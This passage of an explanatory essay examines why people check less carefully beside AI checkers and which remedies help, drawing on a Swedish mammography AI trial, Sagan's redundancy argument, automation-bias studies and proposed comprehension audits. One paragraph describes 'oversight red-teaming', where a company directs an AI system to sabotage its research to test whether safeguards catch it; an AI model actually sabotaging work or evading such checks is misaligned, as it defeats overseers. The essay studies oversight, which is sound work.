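| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers than screening by two people without it and raised almost the same number of false alarms, even though radiologists made 44% fewer readings. Two people are a harder standard to beat than one person working alone.

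The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or below, and two read each one that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score before they began. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or above, but radiologists were told to turn the marks on only after reading the images themselves.

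This arrangement helps explain how results could be better with less human work. The trial saved work by dropping the second reading for most women. A second reading of a low-risk examination rarely finds anything, so the trial kept it for the examinations most likely to show cancer. Lijo's formula similarly puts the most checking where errors are most common.

The scores may also have changed how radiologists judged what they saw. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know when cancer was likely, so that they would dismiss fewer real cancers in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. People tend to dismiss faint targets when targets are rare, and a high score means that cancer is more likely than usual in that examination. The marks then gave radiologists another chance to notice spots they had overlooked.

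The software flagged the riskiest 1.2% of examinations. Radiologists were instructed to recall all of these women except in cases of obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39%, so they were not simply following the software. The benefit also did not shrink as they gained experience. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues think this could reflect practice and growing trust in the AI, but the difference could also be due to chance.

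None of this rules out reduced effort. The published results do not include how long radiologists spent on each reading, or how often they found cancers that the AI had scored low. With AI support, they may have missed more of those cancers but made up for it by finding more of the others. Slightly fewer invasive lobular cancers were detected in the AI-supported group (31 against 40). This type can be hard to see on a mammogram, though this difference too could be chance.

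The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% probably also overstates how many dangerous cancers would otherwise have been missed. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Finding them early may make treatment easier, but some might never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

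### Can another safeguard make things worse?

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the facilities less secure. His argument has three parts, and each applies to AI checkers under different conditions.

The first, which Sagan called social shirking, is loafing among the guards. In his example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's conclusion depends on how quickly effort falls, and that nobody had public data on this. The table compares Sagan's assumption with two alternatives from Bunn, in which each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current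 level.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards are better than one under all three assumptions. A person with a single AI checker is in a similar position, except that the machine performs the same with or without a partner. The person's shirking is therefore unlikely, by itself, to make the pair catch fewer errors than she would alone unless the machine is much weaker than she is, as in the example of the machine that finds 30% of errors.

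Larger groups of reviewers are a greater concern. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) reports that more than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. One crash cannot show that, because the reviewers may all have relied on the same faulty information.

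Sagan's second concern was common-mode error, in which one fault disables every safeguard. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his comparison with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. An AI checker can do similar harm when its wrong advice leads a person into a mistake she would not have made alone. For example, inexperienced readers correctly judged far fewer brain scans unremarkable when shown the AI's false marks. The break-even formula leaves out this harm because it counts only errors present before the check.

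*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's argument as applied to a guard force. Infiltration of the guards by terrorists, a common-mode error, made security fall as the force grew. Shirking alone wasted effort without reducing security, but it made the damage from infiltration worse because managers kept hiring to replace the lost effort. The shirking result depends on the assumption that guards always keep at least 55% of their effectiveness, and it is not based on data from real guards.

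The third part of Sagan's argument is that people take greater risks when they feel protected, as authors might when they expect an AI to catch their mistakes. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its rocket booster. Managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay but changed their minds when an official reminded them that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed, though the cold affected both. Sagan's reading is disputed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to rules and habits that had made such risks seem normal.

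For AI checkers, the greater risk may come from managers who use the added protection to produce more. If an AI reviewer halves the share of changes that reach users with a bug, but the company triples its output, users receive 50% more buggy changes. The Swedish screening programme also used AI to save work, by removing the second radiologist from most examinations, but the number of women screened did not depend on the AI. Before the arrangement became routine, the trial also compared the cancers found and missed.

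## What keeps people checking carefully?

A person who relaxes beside a good AI checker may still catch more errors than she would alone, but she would catch even more if she kept looking carefully. Researchers have tried several ways to keep people checking. Most address mainly one cause of reduced checking, and some make people slower or more suspicious without making them more accurate.

### Making people answer for their decisions

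Accountability makes a person's own work more likely to be evaluated, so it should counter loafing. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in 2000, using flight simulations with an automated aid. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), automation bias fell when people had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Following a wrong instruction without checking it can hurt either one. People who had to answer only for speed would have a reason to check less.

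Accountability has been harder to impose on professionals. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for how they flew a simulator. This had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

Kupfer and colleagues found that reminding people of their responsibility is not enough to make them check more carefully. They asked 93 people to pick the most suitable of ten job applicants, twice, using an AI dashboard that contained errors. One group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision. This group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. But their clicks showed no significant increase in checking, and they chose no better. The reminder did not tell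 them that anyone would examine their work, so it may not have changed their evaluation potential.

The main drawback of accountability is that it takes more time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy took longer over it. They also shared more with the agent, so accountability can change what people do as well as how carefully they do it.

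Individual feedback is the best-supported way to reduce loafing. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting this feedback was enough to restore people's checking and the advantage of working in pairs. But Cymek could offer it because she knew about every failure in her simulated plant. An employer usually learns of a missed error only when it causes trouble, if at all.

### Planting errors

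One way to keep people checking carefully is to plant errors for them to find. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. A screener who spots one is told immediately that it was fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a system in which screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

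Planted errors could help by making targets less rare, so screeners may become less inclined to dismiss a faint one. They also provide feedback that real threats almost never do, which *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests may improve motivation. And they let an employer measure each person's detection rate, though not very precisely. If a screener finds 35 of 50 planted weapons, her true rate could be from about 57% to 83%.

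Evidence that planted targets improve detection is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that in laboratory experiments, occasional planted targets with feedback helped people find rare targets. But in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), inserting known cases into a series of images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Two-person screening is a demanding comparison because a second screener already helps.

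Planting errors for people to catch will probably make them raise more false alarms, since *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that people raise fewer when targets are rare. Planting errors also takes time, and it is dangerous if somebody forgets to remove one. A fictional gun shown to a security screener disappears when the screener responds, but a bug planted in a pull request could reach users.

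Nobody seems to have published a trial of routine planted errors in code review. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal called "oversight red-teaming", in which an AI company tells an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. They point out that the proposal focuses on automated safeguards rather than on the people who are supposed to be watching.

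### Telling people how often the machine is wrong

Over-trust is a mistaken belief, so accurate information should correct it. Kupfer and colleagues warned one group that its dashboard could make errors, without saying how often. In the first task, this group opened an average of 15 detailed pages about the applicants, compared with eight in the unwarned group. The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose significantly better applicants in either task.

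The choices may have been too easy for the warning to show a benefit, since every group got more than 80% of them right. The warned group spent less time on the applicants' overview pages in the first task, though this could be due to chance. The warning may have affected where people looked more than how carefully they checked.

Some people check too little even though they underestimate how reliable the machine is. In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced 94 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Yet students with the aid later estimated that it had announced 81% of events, so telling them the true figure would have given them a reason to check less. They may have missed events because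 they were waiting for a prompt out of habit or concentrating on steering. They also responded correctly to more events overall (89 against 84), so relying on the aid was not a bad strategy.

Information about an AI's weaknesses is more useful when people know which findings came from the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. All four had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what had made the marks, and in 13.6% when they did not.

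When the first opinion was wrong, the radiologists were also more likely to overturn it if it came from the AI. But their final decisions were less accurate after the AI's opinion than after a human's (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI flagged so much healthy tissue that they could not correct all its false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, the radiologists found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed, but wrongly dismissed 13 of the 316 that the first reader had found.

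### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In a blinded check, people examine a case before seeing the AI's answer, then compare their answer with the AI's. They have to search the whole case because they don't yet know where the AI will point. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing" with 199 people. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for instance by delaying it or asking for their own answer first. The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing explanations did. They helped most among people who enjoy demanding mental work, though these people may have the least need for such help.

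Forcing people to think does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the forcing designs also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence among psychiatric patients, and none of the three forcing methods tested reduced bias from AI recommendations.

The order matters more clearly when the AI is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judging whether defendants were guilty were less accurate if they saw an AI's incorrect assessment before making their own judgment than if they saw it afterwards.

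When the AI is usually right, making your own judgement before consulting it can have little benefit. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis.

| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' score before seeing the AI's answer | – | 75% |
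| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The differences in final score and time could both be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so any arrangement that led doctors to follow it more closely would have raised their scores. The result therefore does not show that seeing the AI's answer first makes doctors better at checking it. To measure checking, the researchers would have had to count how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes.

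The AI's second opinion may not have been independent either. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system together with the case. It had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that the doctors' answers had influenced it. An AI second reader also needs blinding, most simply by withholding the person's answer until it finishes its analysis.

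A person who checks before the AI does has to do a full check every time, so the AI saves her little work. Checking first makes sense for a mammogram, but perhaps not for a routine change to a web page.

### Making errors easier to find

When errors are quicker to find, people can spend less time checking and still catch more of them. In the earlier example of an AI that errs in 10% of drafts, suppose that links to sources halve the average time it takes to find an error, from 5 minutes to 2.5. By Lijo's formula, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the share of drafts with a missed error halves, from 0.85% to 0.42%. This improvement doesn't depend on changing how responsible people feel or how much they trust the AI.

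Finding ways to make checking easier is difficult. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighted routes helped people check the hardest mazes, but written directions did not. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which splitting a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions made it easier to verify. But in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people using a more transparent automated aid accepted 61% of its poor recommendations, compared with 51% among those using an ordinary version. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that transparency helped.

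*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how an AI presented and explained its advice. People rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they introduced an error about twice as often as they fixed one. The presentation changed how often they followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. In a case like this, making people more suspicious of the AI would probably lower their accuracy.

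Automated tests are an easy way to check code, but only if they can fail when the code is wrong. For example, a program that crashes on an empty file will still pass tests that use only non-empty files. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Many missed the defects while feeling very confident. They ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

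Smaller pull requests may also help. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) lists fatigue as a possible reason why files late in a review receive no comments, and a reviewer can finish a short change before getting tired. But splitting a large change takes work, and a reviewer who sees only one piece may miss errors in how the pieces fit together. Evidence that smaller changes improve the checking of AI-written code is still indirect.

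### Giving people something only they can check

People are less likely to loaf when the team cannot succeed without their contribution, as in a relay race. In code review, an AI could look for bugs while a person decides whether the change solves the right problem. Maddila and colleagues did something similar at Meta when they hid the AI's fixes from reviewers and left the code's author to handle them.

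However, dividing the work means that each part is checked only once. The person and AI in the earlier example, who find 80% and 70% of errors, together find 94% if both check everything and their misses are unrelated. If each checks half, they find 75%. Even if the person then finds 95% of the errors in her half, because she has more time and knows that nobody else will look, they find only 82.5% in total. Having both check everything would still catch more errors unless she relaxed so much that she found fewer than 42% of the errors the AI missed.

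Dividing the checking between a person and an AI therefore makes most sense when the AI is poor at part of the job, because a second check by the AI adds little there. An experiment on AI-assisted inspection could test this by comparing shared and separate responsibilities while keeping total checking time the same.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose a stronger kind of accountability for AI companies, which increasingly use AI to do their own research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would choose a finished piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They would then spend perhaps 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it, much as in a thesis defence.

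The staff would have to explain, without asking an AI, how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one person would have to explain each important part adequately, though they would not have to explain everything about a neural network's behaviour, which nobody can yet do. Auditors would give little notice, so that staff could not learn the material just for the meeting, and would look for evidence that staff had understood the work when they approved it.

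If a team failed an audit, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its permission to release anything. Managers could not punish individuals for a failed audit, because fear would encourage people to hide what they didn't understand.

Auditing a sample would be enough to detect widespread problems. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance would take 90 audits.

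Comprehension audits are a proposal, and no company has published a trial of them. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That is roughly 45 auditor hours per audit, too much for routine pull requests. They acknowledge that if a pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed the gaps.

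The audits might also encourage people to check more carefully all the time. To support this, Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Mosier's group, which found that people who feel accountable verify more. But the 1998 experiment found no significant effect from imposing accountability on pilots, and audits are imposed too. A person can also understand code well and still miss a bug in it, so companies would need to measure missed errors as well as understanding.

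Yu and colleagues suggest cheaper measures for reviewers of agent-written code, though no one seems to have tested them for this purpose. Companies could rotate reviewers so that no one reviews too much of an agent's work, or show them how their approval rates change alongside later defects. They could also have someone recheck the work of any reviewer who has approved many pull requests in a row.

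Rotating reviewers could backfire if it replaces people who have learned an agent's weaknesses with people who haven't. Streaks of approvals are common when the code is good. A reviewer who rightly approves 95% of pull requests has a 36% chance of approving all of any given 20 in a row, so a streak is a reason to look at her reviews but isn't evidence that she has become careless.

### Which remedy fits which cause?

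Accountability or accurate information alone can fail to keep people checking carefully. In the earlier examples, Maria either counted only half the loss from a missed error or believed that an AI with a 10% error rate made errors in only 1% of reports. The table shows how long she would check each report if both, one or neither of these were true.

| | Believes the AI errs in 1% of reports | Knows the AI errs in 10% of reports |
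|---|---|---|
| Counts half the loss | No checking | 8.8 minutes |
| Counts the whole loss | 0.8 minutes | 12.3 minutes |

If Maria both loafs and over-trusts the AI, making her fully accountable adds less than a minute of checking. Telling her the true error rate adds almost nine minutes, but she still stops too early. A manager who tried only accountability might wrongly conclude that Maria doesn't care about mistakes.

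Neither remedy directly addresses other causes of missed errors. People who look only where the AI has pointed need to search before they see its findings. For people who dismiss faint errors because errors are rare, planting errors and giving feedback is a better choice. Reviewers with too much to read need smaller changes, more colleagues or fewer pull requests, since extra accountability would not give them more time.

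Pressure to check more does harm when checking less is rational. If the AI errs in only 0.5% of reports, Maria should check at most a sample of them. But if her manager reacted so harshly to mistakes that a missed error felt ten times as bad to her as it is, she would spend nine minutes checking each report, and the errors she caught would save an average of two and a half minutes per report.
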